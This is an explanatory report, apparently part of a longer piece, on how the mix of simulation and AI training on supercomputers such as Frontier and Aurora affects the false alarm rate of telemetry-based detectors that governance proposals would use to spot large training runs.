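# Simulation and AI shares of supercomputer time, and the number of research jobs a training detector would wrongly flag

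## Why the mix of work on a machine decides how many alarms are wrong

Supercomputers and cloud data centres use the same chips for scientific simulation and AI training. Simulation means computing the behaviour of a physical system, such as the atmosphere or a protein in water, from equations, while training means adjusting a model's parameters on data. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that a regulator or cloud provider detect training from readings such as the chips' power draw and memory use. A program that does this will sometimes mistake a climate simulation for AI training. How often this happens depends partly on how good the program is and partly on how much of the machine's work is training.

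### The case for watching the chips

Rules on advanced AI often apply only to models whose training took more than a set amount of arithmetic. From October 2023 to January 2025, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any training run that used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Rep. Trahan's office (2026) used the same threshold in its July summary of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Trahan has since revised. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that reaching this threshold takes tens of thousands of 2024-generation accelerators about three months. An accelerator is a chip, usually a GPU (graphics processing unit), that does most of the arithmetic in both AI and simulation.

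According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), American state bills often use a high training threshold too, while European thresholds are lower. California and New York have enacted laws of this kind, and both put duties only on the model's developer. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would also have put duties on compute providers, the firms that own the machines. So for now, a regulator would mostly learn of a large training run from the developer.

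Stricter rules are under discussion. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three federal bills, none of them law as of early December 2026. One, the SAFE AI Act, would let a government body hold companies to limits on the inputs to frontier model development, presumably including computing power. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a September 2026 bill from Sen. Sanders's office, describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new regulator is running, along with a search for international agreements. A company that broke a pause or a cap would have a strong reason not to report it, so it would matter a good deal whether outsiders could recognise training.

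The same problem arises between states, which start with less trust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that a state may refuse to limit its own AI work unless it can check that others are doing the same. They split the checking into two tasks, confirming that the operator has accurately declared how a data centre is used and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. A training detector could help with the second. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) is motivated by a similar worry, that someone could secretly use a large cluster for training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, say that a regulating authority must at least be able to tell how an operator uses its computing power.

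A verifier could avoid the classification problem by having everyone switch off their chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rejects this because it would stop AI systems that may be doing valuable or even critical work, and looks instead for methods that stop large training runs while letting permitted computing continue. Scientific simulation is permitted under any of these proposals, so a scheme that keeps interrupting it fails at part of its purpose, even if it catches every training run.

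### What runs on the machines

A supercomputer consists of many computers, called nodes, each typically holding several accelerators. Facilities measure time in node-hours. One node-hour is the use of one node, with all its accelerators, for one hour. A research group usually applies for an allocation, a number of node-hours that the facility grants to a project in advance, and draws on it by submitting jobs. A job is one run of a program, and software called the scheduler decides where and when each job runs. One project may submit thousands of jobs, and it may not use its whole allocation.

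Besides simulation and training, these machines run graphics, ordinary data analysis and inference, which means running a trained model without changing its parameters. Answering a chatbot user's question is inference, and so is screening a million candidate molecules with a finished model. A training detector is a classifier that labels work as training or not training from readings such as power, memory use and utilisation (how busy the chip is). Graphics, data analysis and inference all count as not training.

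The people proposing detection know that science shares the hardware. Heim and colleagues point out that all frontier AI work will run on accelerators but that not all work on accelerators is AI, and they give scientific computing as an example. They expect that observable properties of the work can probably separate the two. Baker and colleagues list some other ways out:

- The operator could move its non-AI work to chips that aren't specialised for AI.
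- It could do the same task with a neural network, so that the verifier can check it as AI work.
- The verifier could examine the code, or the way data moves between chips.
- Where the work isn't sensitive, the verifier could simply look at it without any special protection for secrets.

A national laboratory that bought its accelerators largely to run simulations would be hard to persuade to move work to other chips. Looking at the flagged work is much more promising there, because much climate and materials research isn't secret, and a short conversation with the research group might be enough to resolve an alarm. But someone has to have that conversation after every alarm, so the number of false alarms determines whether this is a minor chore or a full-time job for a team of inspectors.

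### A count of 1,000 jobs

Suppose a machine runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training. The detector classifies each job once, correctly flagging 99% of the training jobs and wrongly flagging 3% of the others.

| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | about 20 | about 0 | 20 |
| All other jobs | about 29 | about 951 | 980 |

The detector raises about 49 flags, of which about 20 are right and about 29 are wrong. An inspector who follows up a flag on this machine will more often than not find permitted work.

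The two percentages are the detector's detection rate (the fraction of training it labels as training, here 99%) and its false positive rate (the fraction of non-training work it labels as training, here 3%). Its precision, the fraction of flagged jobs that really are training, is about 40%. The training share, 20 jobs in 1,000 or 2%, is called the base rate.

These rates are in the range that real detectors reach. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured 98.90% and 3.06% in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. The figure of 20 training jobs is made up, and changing it greatly changes the share of flags that are wrong. On a machine where 500 of the 1,000 jobs are training, the same detector raises about 495 correct flags and 15 wrong ones, for a precision of 97%. If none of the jobs are training, it raises 30 flags, all of them wrong.

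When the number of training jobs falls from 500 to 20, the number of wrong flags only roughly doubles, from 15 to 29, but the share of flags that are wrong rises from 3% to about 60%. Someone running a research facility will probably care most about the number, since a scientist has to explain each wrongly flagged job. A regulator deciding how seriously to take a flag needs to know the share.

The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of hearing that a detector wrongly flags 3% of innocent cases and concluding that a flag has a 97% chance of being right. Stefan Axelsson applied this point to computer security in 2000. Software that looks for break-ins examines vast amounts of ordinary activity to find very few attacks, so its alarms are of little use unless its false positive rate is extremely low. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field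 still had no clear idea how low that rate needs to be.

A precision figure from a detector experiment can likewise mislead when applied to a supercomputer. Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.39%, meaning about one flag in forty was wrong. But 867 of the 1,404 program runs they recorded were training, because they wanted plenty of examples to learn from. Their data therefore resemble the machine with 500 training jobs. With nearly the same error rates and 2% training, the precision would be about 40%, as in the table.

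How many wrong flags are too many depends on what happens after a flag. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate "may be prohibitively high", given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A 5% false positive rate would mean 49 wrong flags in the example. To reduce the harm, they suggest that the cloud provider ask customers to declare what they intend to run, compare the declarations with the detector's results, and investigate further where the results are uncertain. A flag would then start an inquiry, and a wrong one would take up some staff time and cause some annoyance.

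A detector's operator also has some control over the false positive rate. Rahman and Tajdari's detector outputs a probability that the work is training, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it is flagged. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, and a cloud provider to set it high to avoid bothering paying customers. With a higher threshold, the detector misses more training.

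Heim and colleagues would first set aside everything too small to matter, based on how many accelerators a customer has and for how long, so the detector would not run on all 1,000 jobs. This should cut the number of false alarms a lot, but the number would then depend on the mix of work among the large jobs that remain, which may not resemble the mix on the whole machine. The cut-off may also have to come down over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that progress in distributed training may make small clusters useful for a large run once someone combines them.

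### Two inputs from separate sources

An estimate for a real machine therefore needs the detector's error rate and the mix of work, including the non-AI science share, the fraction of jobs that are scientific computing without AI. The error rate and the training share are enough to calculate the total number of wrong flags, but not how many of them are on scientists' jobs. In the example, the 980 other jobs could be mostly inference or mostly simulation. If 700 of them are simulations, and the detector makes mistakes equally often on every sort of non-training work, about 21 of the 29 wrong flags are on simulations, compared with about 3 if only 100 are simulations.

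Information about the mix comes from award records, which list the projects that received time on a machine, from facilities' published reports, and from a few studies of the jobs that ran. Facilities keep these records to account for their time and to plan, and neither purpose requires separating training from inference. Many of the figures are also in node-hours, which can show a very different mix from a count of jobs. If a machine runs 10 training jobs of 500 node-hours each and 990 simulations of 5 node-hours each, training uses about half of the node-hours but makes up 1% of the jobs.

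Researchers measure a detector's error rate by running programs they have chosen and checking whether the detector labels them correctly. Heim and colleagues doubt that such results apply to a working data centre, where software and hardware vary far more than in a test. The detector also usually labels a short window of readings, perhaps 30 seconds long, while a job may run for hours.

Of the 537 non-training runs that Rahman and Tajdari recorded, 352 were AI inference and 65 were scientific computing. The rest included cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. Their 3.06% is an average over all these runs, so the rate for a climate model could be well above or below it.

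## What counts as simulation, as AI use and as AI training

Estimates of how much AI a supercomputer runs can differ widely depending on whether they count projects, jobs or chip time. Suppose a group simulates battery materials for eleven months and then spends an afternoon training a neural network on the results. The project uses AI, but nearly all of its jobs don't, and the chips spend only one afternoon of the year on training.

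A detector works from a short stretch of readings, so it can only indicate whether the chips are training at that moment. An award record is written before the work starts, so it shows at best whether the project planned to use AI. An entry in the fact sheets of INCITE (2026), a US Department of Energy programme that awards time on the department's largest machines, gives little more than a title, a discipline, the node-hours and a short summary. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility lists one award for building "huge ensembles of weather extremes using machine learning algorithms", which could mean training weather models, running finished ones, or both. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a US workshop on computing for AI research, notes that it would be useful to know whether resources went to training or to other AI tasks.

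Even a project with a definite label can run a different kind of work. *Aurora* (2025), which describes the supercomputer of that name, lists early projects with labels such as "simulation" and "learning". The listed code for MatML, one of the learning projects, is BerkeleyGW, which calculates the behaviour of electrons in a material from quantum mechanics, so the chips are doing simulation while it runs.

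### The 2022 survey of Summit

*Learning to Scale the Summit* (Joubert, Messer and colleagues, 2022) labels the projects on Summit, then the fastest supercomputer in the United States. Summit, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, had over 4,600 nodes with six GPUs in each. The paper covers 662 project-years (one project in one year) between 2018 and 2022. Of these, 352 were small awards at the facility director's discretion and 147 were INCITE awards. The rest came from two other Department of Energy programmes, from COVID-19 research and from finalists for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for large-scale computing.

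Their main source was the proposals, which ran to about ten pages for the larger programmes and about one page for discretionary awards. They put each project-year in one of three classes:

- "Active" projects used AI in that year.
- "Inactive" projects had used AI earlier, planned or were considering it, or had a closely linked companion project that used it.
- "None" meant that the proposal made no serious mention of AI.

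Joubert and colleagues counted a project as using AI only if its team had consciously chosen to use it and had said so. This excluded teams whose only use of AI was a mathematical library that its vendor had tuned with machine learning, which the teams may not have known.

They also recorded the main way in which each project used AI:

- detecting faults in a run
- improving a mathematical step, such as solving a large system of equations
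- replacing one part of a simulation with a learned model
- steering a computation, for example towards cases it has sampled too little
- replacing a whole simulation with a learned approximation, called a surrogate
- analysing the results of simulations
- running simulation and learning in a loop, each feeding the other
- classifying data, with little or no simulation

Another category held umbrella projects with several uses, and one more held projects whose use was unclear. All these categories describe what the AI is for. A surrogate project would fall in the same category whether it spent most of its time training the surrogate, running it, or running the simulations that supply its data.

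About a third of projects over the machine's life so far were actively using AI, and another 8% were classed as inactive. In INCITE, the active share rose from 20% in 2019 to about 31%, with another 28% inactive. The most common use of AI was to replace part of a simulation.

AI use has grown a good deal since then, so these percentages are out of date, but the limits of the method apply to any count based on proposals. Discretionary awards made up more than half of the project-years but received only about a fifth of the machine's time, so a percentage of projects mostly reflects the small ones. Joubert and colleagues could also add up the node-hours awarded to AI-using projects, but this counts all of a project's time as AI, however little of it went there. They explicitly did not measure the computing devoted to AI, arguing that such a measure could understate the importance of a learned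 model that needs very little computing but saves a great deal of simulation. That is a good reason for a study of how AI contributes to science, but a detector responds to what the chips are doing, regardless of its scientific importance.

Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, counted publications instead. They looked for papers that mention supercomputing in their acknowledgments, then searched the titles, abstracts and keywords for AI terms. About 16% of the supercomputing papers from 2024 used AI, roughly half the figure for INCITE on Summit. Some of the gap must arise because their papers draw on machines of every kind around the world. The counting rule probably matters too, because a small AI component is enough to classify a project as active but may never appear in a paper's abstract. They also found that almost 15%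 of supercomputing papers applied AI and 4% worked on advancing it. Neither figure measures training, since applying AI often involves training a standard model on new data, and advancing it can be pure theory.

### Work that mixes simulation and AI

Molecular dynamics computes the motion of atoms in small time steps, each of which requires the force on every atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers often train a model to predict them. In the standard form, set out in *Stein Kernelized Molecular Dynamics for Active Learning of Interatomic Potentials* (Zou, Birks and colleagues, 2026), the model computes an energy V(x, θ) from the atoms' positions x and its own parameters θ, and the force on an atom is minus the derivative of V with respect to that atom's position. During a simulation, x changes at every step and θ stays fixed. During training,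 the positions are fixed examples, and an optimiser changes θ to reduce the squared errors in the predicted energies and forces.

A simulation with a learned force model runs inference at every time step. *Train for Accuracy, Execute at Scale* (2026) reports the speed of such models inside LAMMPS, a molecular dynamics program, as inference time. These simulations should be labelled as AI use without training, and a training detector that flags one is wrong. A detector might make this mistake because the chips calculate derivatives of a neural network during both training and these simulations.

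If a team used a learned force model only because it had become standard practice, Joubert and colleagues would not count the team as using AI. A detector's label shouldn't depend on what the team knew, so a job uses AI if a learned model is running on the chips. Software that was once tuned with machine learning doesn't qualify, because no learned model runs.

Knowing that a project is labelled AI is not enough to tell whether it is training a model. Three Gordon Bell finalists on Summit were AI projects whose largest runs were almost the same size, but only one was training. It trained neural networks to recognise extreme weather, on 4,560 nodes. The other two simulated atoms with learned force models, on 4,560 and 4,650 nodes.

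A simulation with one learned component is similar. Argonne National Laboratory lists a 2025 award of a million node-hours on Frontier, Summit's successor, for "deep learning wall-modeled large eddy simulations". These simulations compute the large swirls in a flow of air and approximate the rest, and the learned part presumably handles the air close to a surface. Running the simulation with an already trained component counts as AI use but not as training. A separate job that fits the component to data counts as training. The award notice doesn't give the split of node-hours between the two.

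Loops that alternate simulation and retraining are harder to label. *MOFA* (Yan, Hudson and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for porous materials that capture carbon dioxide. A generative model proposed molecular building blocks, simulations tested the resulting materials, and the model was retrained on the best of them. The largest run used 450 nodes (1,800 GPUs) of the Polaris supercomputer for three hours. Retraining ran on one dedicated node, about 0.2% of the total, in rounds of 30 to 300 seconds.

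Retraining on that one node made a big difference. In a smaller run on 32 nodes, switching off retraining cut the number of stable materials found in the first 90 minutes from 313 to 133. Joubert and colleagues worried about undercounting this sort of contribution. For monitoring, though, the 450-node run as a whole counts as AI use in which training is not the main computation. A detector that watched the retraining node would be right to flag it, but it would be a mistake to apply that flag to all 450 nodes.

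Zou and colleagues ran a similar loop as separate jobs, each on one GPU. In each round, they simulated a silicon surface with a learned force model, took 30 arrangements of atoms from the simulation, calculated the correct energies and forces with quantum mechanics, and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the results. The quantum-mechanical calculations took about 36 GPU-hours per round, and the fine-tuning took 5 to 11 minutes. The fine-tuning job counts as training, and the simulation counts as AI use without training. The quantum-mechanical jobs involve no AI, even though their only purpose is to produce training data.

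Training accounted for less than 1% of the GPU-hours in this work. It would account for one in three jobs if the 30 calculations in a round ran as a single job, and one in 32 if each calculation ran as its own job.

The last case is screening with a trained model. *Protein-Ligand Docking Surrogate Models* (2021) describes a model that predicts how well a molecule binds to a protein of the COVID-19 virus. It screened a billion molecules per protein in under a day. The screening jobs count as AI use but not as AI training, no matter how central AI is to the project.

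Labelling would be easier if researchers always ran training, inference and simulation as separate jobs. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) recommends this because the three need different resources. But *Integrating and Characterizing HPC Task Runtime Systems for hybrid AI-HPC workloads* (Merzky, Titov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for large campaigns that obtains one block of nodes from the scheduler and runs many different tasks inside it. One such campaign is a search for drugs on Frontier, in which training a surrogate takes up to 4 nodes, running the surrogate takes up to 128, and simulations take up to 625. A block containing all of these would appear in the scheduler's log as one job.

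### Why the training share is lower than the share of AI projects

A project needs only one AI component to count as an AI project, and training that component is often a small part of the work. Generating the data can take far more computing than the training. In *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025), quantum-mechanical calculations took about 95% of the computing needed to produce a force model, and simulations and fitting took the rest. After training, a team may use the model for months. Training can also happen somewhere else. *AI-coupled HPC Workflow Applications, Middleware and Performance* (Brewer, Gainaru and colleagues, 2024) reports that projects that use AI to steer simulations usually train the model beforehand and run only inference alongside the simulations. Some of Summit's AI projects used methods such as linear regression,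 which usually take very little computing to fit.

One exception is a second experiment in which Zou and colleagues obtained the correct energies and forces from an existing learned model, which takes much less computation than quantum mechanics. With their own method, simulation took about 13 minutes per round and fine-tuning again took 5 to 11, so training took between a quarter and a half of the combined time.

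Training also accounts for most accelerator use when the original simulation doesn't run on accelerators. *Deterministic and probabilistic neural surrogates of global hybrid-Vlasov simulations* (2026) describes surrogates for a simulation of plasma in space. One stage of training took over 70 hours on 32 GPUs, or more than 2,200 GPU-hours, while the original simulation runs on ordinary processors. A monitor that covered only accelerators would record mostly training. Training can also take up most of the computing when the trained model takes little computing to run. *SupraTITO* (2026), a model that generates the motion of molecules, took about 1,300 GPU-hours to train and needs about two minutes for each trajectory. Its users would have to generate some 39,000 trajectories one at a time before running it took as much computing as training it.

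The training share of a whole machine therefore depends mostly on how many projects exist mainly to build a model. In an invented example, 100 projects receive equal time and 33 of them use AI. If 30 of those 33 spend 1% of their time on training and the other three spend 80%, training takes 2.7% of the machine's time, nearly all of it in those three projects. If ten spend 80% and 23 spend 1%, training takes about 8%. The share of projects that use AI is therefore not enough to work out the training share.

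### When a flag on a scientist is correct

Projects that exist to build a model are common enough to affect the count of wrong flags. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI Initiative projects receive NAIRR, INCITE awards for foundation models*, six of the laboratory's projects received computing time to train and test scientific foundation models, which are large models meant to serve many later uses. A detector that flags one of these training runs is correct, and counting the flag as an error because the work is science would overstate the detector's error rate.

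A run can count as AI training without being covered by AI regulation. JD Supra's summary of a proposed US rule for cloud providers describes a training run as the process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This description fits a weather model as well as a chatbot, but the rule would require reports only on large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the European Union's guidelines place specialised models, such as those for weather forecasting, outside the rules for general-purpose AI, even if their training took more than 10^23 operations.

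The scientist may have to answer questions either way, so a facility might reasonably want to know about these flags too. But reducing the detector's false positive rate won't remove them. Removing them would take other information, such as a declaration of what the model is for.

### The labelling rule

The estimates from here on use three labels. "Main computation" means more than half of the accelerator time.

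| Label | Rule | Examples | A flag is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training is the main computation | Training a foundation model; a separate fine-tuning job | Correct |
| Other AI use | A learned model runs or trains, but training is not the main computation | Simulation with a learned force model; screening with a finished model; the carbon-capture loop | Usually wrong |
| No AI | No learned model runs or trains | A conventional climate simulation; quantum-mechanical calculations that produce training data | Wrong |

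The rule is meant for jobs, but where only award records exist, it has to be applied to whole projects, often based on a title and a few sentences. Hardware counters, which record what the chips did, can sometimes provide a better basis. Project labels probably understate the no-AI share, because many AI projects also run ordinary simulations. However, they overstate it when a project uses a learned force model that its proposal doesn't mention.

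A flag on a job without AI is always an error, but a flag on other AI use may be correct because the job may have included a real burst of retraining. Counting every flag on other AI use as an error therefore slightly overstates the number of mistakes.

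## Shares estimated from time awards on Frontier and Aurora

Frontier, at Oak Ridge, and Aurora, at Argonne, are the US Department of Energy's two largest machines for open research. In 2026, projects that mainly train AI models received about 7% of the time awarded through INCITE on Frontier and about 17% on Aurora. INCITE awards only 60% of each machine's time, so the share for a whole machine is much less certain.

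### How researchers get time

INCITE is the largest of three routes to time on Frontier and Aurora. It awards 60% of the available time, according to its announcement of the 2026 awards (INCITE, 2025). Researchers anywhere in the world may apply. Panels of outside experts, one for each discipline, judge the science, the facilities check that the project is technically ready, and a committee makes the final choice. An award is usually 500,000 to 1,000,000 node-hours on either machine, according to ALCF, the Argonne centre that runs Aurora.

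Applicants for 2026 asked for more than 141 million node-hours on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris, about twice what they received. The mix of work on the machines therefore partly reflects the committee's choices and could change a good deal in a single year.

The second route is the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which distributes 10% to 30% of the time. Its year runs from July to June, so two rounds of ALCC awards overlap with each INCITE year. The DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* for 2026–27 offers about 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora. ALCC favours high-risk projects close to the department's mission, and the department's programme managers help select them. ALCC directs requests for very large allocations to INCITE.

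Facility directors hand out most of the remaining time at their discretion, usually in small awards. The programmes' rules allow this share to be from 10% to 30% of the total, but the published awards suggest it is close to 10%. INCITE's 2026 awards on Frontier add up to at least 37.6 million node-hours. If that is 60% of the time, ALCC's 20 million is about 32%, slightly more than its limit. The same calculation for Aurora gives 33%. The actual split is probably close to 60% for INCITE, 30% for ALCC and 10% for the directors.

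### The 2026 awards

The tally below covers 75 of INCITE's fact sheets for 2026. It omits three projects listed in the file's index under the names Gangrade, Collins and Kotamarthi. Collins's award is for time on Polaris. If either of the other two received a million node-hours on Frontier or Aurora, that machine's training share would change by less than three percentage points.

Each project gets one of three labels (training, other AI use or no AI) based on its summary. A project counts as having no AI if its team only expects the results to help someone train a model later.

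| | Frontier | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 51 | 36 |
| Node-hours awarded | 37.6 million | 29.3 million |
| Training | 2.6 million (7.0%) | 5.1 million (17.2%) |
| Other AI use | 5.1 million (13.6%) | 8.1 million (27.7%) |
| No AI | 29.9 million (79.4%) | 16.2 million (55.1%) |

The low estimate for AI, which counts only training, is therefore 7% on Frontier and 17% on Aurora. The high estimate, which counts every project that actively uses AI, is 21% on Frontier and 45% on Aurora. Adding the two machines together makes no sense, because their nodes hold different numbers and kinds of accelerators.

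More than half of the INCITE time on Aurora went to projects with no AI, although Aurora is, in the words of INCITE's announcement, "recognized as the world's fastest AI machine". The largest project without AI, a set of simulations of exploding stars, received 2.45 million node-hours.

### The projects that mainly train models

Aurora's high training share comes mostly from one project, AuroraGPT, an attempt to build large language models for science. It received 3 million node-hours, which is three times the top of the usual range and 59% of all the training time in the Aurora tally. That is enough to run about 340 of Aurora's more than 10,000 nodes for a year. Without AuroraGPT, Aurora's training share would be just under 8%, close to Frontier's.

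The AuroraGPT team plans models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters, trained on general text, code and scientific data. The other Aurora projects are more specialised. One received a million node-hours for models that combine several kinds of information about materials, another received 550,000 node-hours to scale up a model that designs proteins from written descriptions, and a third received 400,000 for a model of whole genomes.

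Frontier has four training projects of similar size:

- A project on biological networks received 750,000 node-hours to fine-tune a 400-billion-parameter language model.
- A medical project received 700,000, plus 100,000 on Aurora. It has already trained models with 1.6 billion and 13.6 billion parameters on US veterans' health records, and now plans one with 100 billion.
- A model of turbulent flow received 650,000. Its developers have already run their training code on 32,768 of Frontier's GPUs.
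- A model for interpreting images of plants received 520,000.

Not all jobs in these projects are training. AuroraGPT's hours also cover evaluating the finished models, and the biological networks project plans to use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from how well they score. Generating the answers is inference, and it can take a large part of the computing.

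### Borderline projects

On both machines, other AI use is a larger category than training, and it includes most of the projects that are hard to classify. Several projects have AI in their titles but seem to spend most of their time on simulation.

| Project | Node-hours | What the computing is for | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surrogates for plasma turbulence | 600,000 on Frontier | More than a million simulations, then training on the results | Other AI use |
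| Protein interactions in disease | 700,000 on Frontier | Training and running models of proteins, with no split given | Other AI use |
| Foundation models for RNA drugs | 1.3 million on Aurora | Quantum-mechanical calculations that supply a model's training data | Other AI use |
| AI-controlled geothermal modelling | 1 million on Frontier | Simulation of hot fractured rock, with AI adjusting the level of detail | Other AI use |
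| Energetic particles in fusion plasmas | 1 million on each machine | Plasma simulation together with deep learning | Other AI use |
| Combustion in hypersonic engines | 400,000 on Frontier | Simulation; others may later train models on the data | No AI |
| Database of chemical reaction rates | 1.2 million on Aurora | Quantum chemistry; the database may help AI models later | No AI |

The plasma turbulence project is probably labelled correctly. Its new simulations each take about 60 times as much computing as an earlier, simpler kind, and the team wants more than a million of them. The protein project could be mainly simulation or mainly training. If both projects were mainly training, Frontier's training share would rise from 7% to about 10%. Counting the RNA project as training would raise Aurora's training share from 17% to about 22%, but the fact sheet describes far more quantum mechanics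 than model-building.

A simple search of project titles would do worse. Projects with terms such as "AI", "deep learning", "foundation model" or "language model" in their titles received about 14% of the Frontier time and 32% of the Aurora time, nearly twice the training share on each machine. The search would also miss some training projects, such as the plant model, whose title, "Phenotype Anything Model", contains none of the usual terms.

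Researchers competing for time have good reason to mention AI when funders are keen on it. If every project whose summary mentions AI or machine learning counted as AI, even if the only link is a possible future use of its data, the high estimates would rise to 26% on Frontier and 52% on Aurora. The low estimates are less exposed to this problem, because it's much harder to present a fluid simulation as the training of a 100-billion-parameter model than to add a sentence about machine learning to its proposal.

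### What the simulations are

The projects without AI vary a lot, and a detector may wrongly flag some kinds more often than others. On Frontier, about 17% of INCITE time went to molecular dynamics with no stated use of a learned model. About 15% went to astrophysics and about 15% to simulations of flowing or burning fluids, mostly for aircraft and engines. Another 10% went to lattice QCD, which computes the behaviour of quarks on a grid of points in space and time. On Aurora, lattice QCD took about 15%.

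These shares are large enough that one badly handled type of simulation could produce most of the false alarms. For example, a detector that worked well on everything except molecular dynamics would still make mistakes on a body of work more than twice as large as all of Frontier's INCITE training.

Some of this molecular dynamics may include AI that the summaries don't mention. Two Frontier projects, with a combined 1.5 million node-hours, simulate radiation damage and the failure of tungsten, and neither summary names the method for computing the forces between atoms. If both use learned force models, the share of Frontier's INCITE time without AI is 75% rather than 79%.

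### Changes since 2025

Comparing years is difficult because a few large awards can change the result. The 2025 tally covers 45 projects, a little over half of that year's awards, and is based on the fact sheets from INCITE (2024). These projects are the first alphabetically by title, from "3D Imaging" to "Heteropolymer Design". They received 24.2 million node-hours on Frontier and 14.1 million on Aurora. The table compares them with the 2026 projects in the same part of the alphabet.

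| Share of node-hours | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, training | 0% | 4% |
| Frontier, any AI use | 12% to 18% | 23% |
| Aurora, training | 17% | 17% |
| Aurora, any AI use | 31% | 46% |

The range for Frontier in 2025 depends on two projects. One refers only to "data driven models", and the other plans to develop a machine learning method from its simulations of proteins passing through tiny pores.

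AI use clearly grew in this part of the list, but the evidence that training grew is much weaker. Frontier's training share for 2025 is zero only because one award, a million node-hours for simulations of air flow with an embedded neural network, was not counted as training. Counting it would raise the share to 4%, the same as in 2026. The 2026 share rises to 7% in the full list, because three of Frontier's four training projects that year have titles that begin with M, P or T and so fall outside this part. A complete 2025 count might also include training projects from later in the list.

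The share on Aurora held steady at 17%, but individual awards changed a lot. AuroraGPT's award rose from 770,000 node-hours to 3 million. A 2025 project on language models for genomes received 1.6 million, while one of its co-investigators received 400,000 for similar work in 2026. A team that trained a model of crystals with 200,000 node-hours on Polaris in 2025 now has a million on Aurora for a broader materials model. There are so few training projects that a single decision by the awards committee can affect the share more than a year's growth in scientists' interest in AI.

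### From INCITE to the whole machine

Suppose that a fraction a of INCITE time goes to AI, and a fraction b of all the other time. The share for the whole machine is then

0.6a + 0.4b.

Without any information about the other time, b could be anything from 0 to 1, so the whole-machine share lies between 0.6a and 0.6a + 0.4. That range is 40 percentage points wide even with a perfect tally of INCITE. If a is 15%, for example, the share is between 9% and 49%.

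Information about ALCC would narrow this a lot. If ALCC controls 30% of the time and c is the fraction of it that goes to AI, the share is

0.6a + 0.3c + 0.1d,

where d is the fraction for discretionary time. Knowing c would cut the width of the range from 40 points to 10. This should be feasible, since ALCC publishes summaries of its projects and there are few of them. In the 2025–26 round it made 56 awards across three facilities, according to ALCF, and 25 of those were on Aurora or Polaris.

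ALCC's AI share could be higher or lower than INCITE's. The department's programme managers can respond quickly when AI becomes a government priority, which would raise the share. But training a large model takes a lot of supercomputer time, and ALCC directs the largest requests to INCITE, which would lower it. The last column of the table assumes that ALCC's AI share is between half and twice INCITE's, and still allows discretionary time to be all AI or none.

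| | INCITE only | Whole machine, no assumption about the rest | Whole machine, with the ALCC assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, training | 7% | 4% to 44% | 5% to 18% |
| Frontier, any AI use | 21% | 12% to 52% | 15% to 35% |
| Aurora, training | 17% | 10% to 50% | 13% to 31% |
| Aurora, any AI use | 45% | 27% to 67% | 34% to 64% |

The factor of two is a guess, so the last column is less reliable than the one before it. The lower limits don't depend much on the guess, because they come mostly from INCITE. The upper limits are probably too high, because they would be reached only if every discretionary project were an AI project.

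The same calculation gives the share of each machine's time that goes to projects without AI, for which any flag would be wrong. On Frontier, this share is between 48% and 88% with no assumption about the rest, and between 65% and 85% with the ALCC assumption. For Aurora, the ranges are 33% to 73% and 36% to 66%. So most of Frontier's time very likely goes to simulation, while AI-using projects might take more or less than half of Aurora's time.

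### Awarded time and actual training

Projects often don't use all the time they are awarded, so ALCC takes back a percentage of unused hours on 1 November and 1 March and gives them to other projects. Unused time affects the training share most on Aurora, because so much of the training time there belongs to AuroraGPT. If AuroraGPT used half of its hours and every other project used all of its own, the training share of INCITE time would fall from 17% to 13%. If the training projects used all of their hours and the others used 80%, it would rise to 21%.

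The two facilities' annual operational assessment reports give hours delivered as totals for a whole programme, which can't be used to correct for one large project that runs late. Argonne's report for 2024 also mainly describes Polaris rather than Aurora, because general users got access to Aurora only in early 2025.

A bigger conceptual problem is that the tally gives each project a single label. Training projects spend some time on other things, and projects in the other AI category do some training, so the errors partly cancel. If training projects spend 80% of their time on training and other AI projects spend 5%, training takes about 6% of INCITE time on Frontier and 15% on Aurora, slightly less than the tally gives. If the other AI projects instead spend 25%, the figures are 9% and 21%. The 7% estimate for Frontier is therefore not a strict minimum, but doubling it would require a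 surprising amount of training in projects not labeled as training.

Discretionary time is the hardest part to check because a one-page request to test a code, like those on Summit, may not show whether the code is a simulation or a neural network. Discretionary projects get around 10% of the time, so they can't change the overall mix of node-hours very much. They could have a much larger effect on a count of jobs, since many small projects testing their codes can submit a lot of short runs.

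## Shares on JUPITER and other national machines outside the United States

JUPITER, at Jülich in western Germany, is Europe's first exascale supercomputer, meaning it can do at least 10^18 calculations per second. Its German funders have set aside about 7% of a year's time on it for projects that build generative AI models. The AI share of the whole machine is probably several times higher, because teams can also get time for AI through programmes open to all kinds of research. Published figures for the mix of work on Leonardo in Italy, LUMI in Finland and Alps in Switzerland differ widely, partly because each centre sorts its projects differently.

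### Who controls JUPITER

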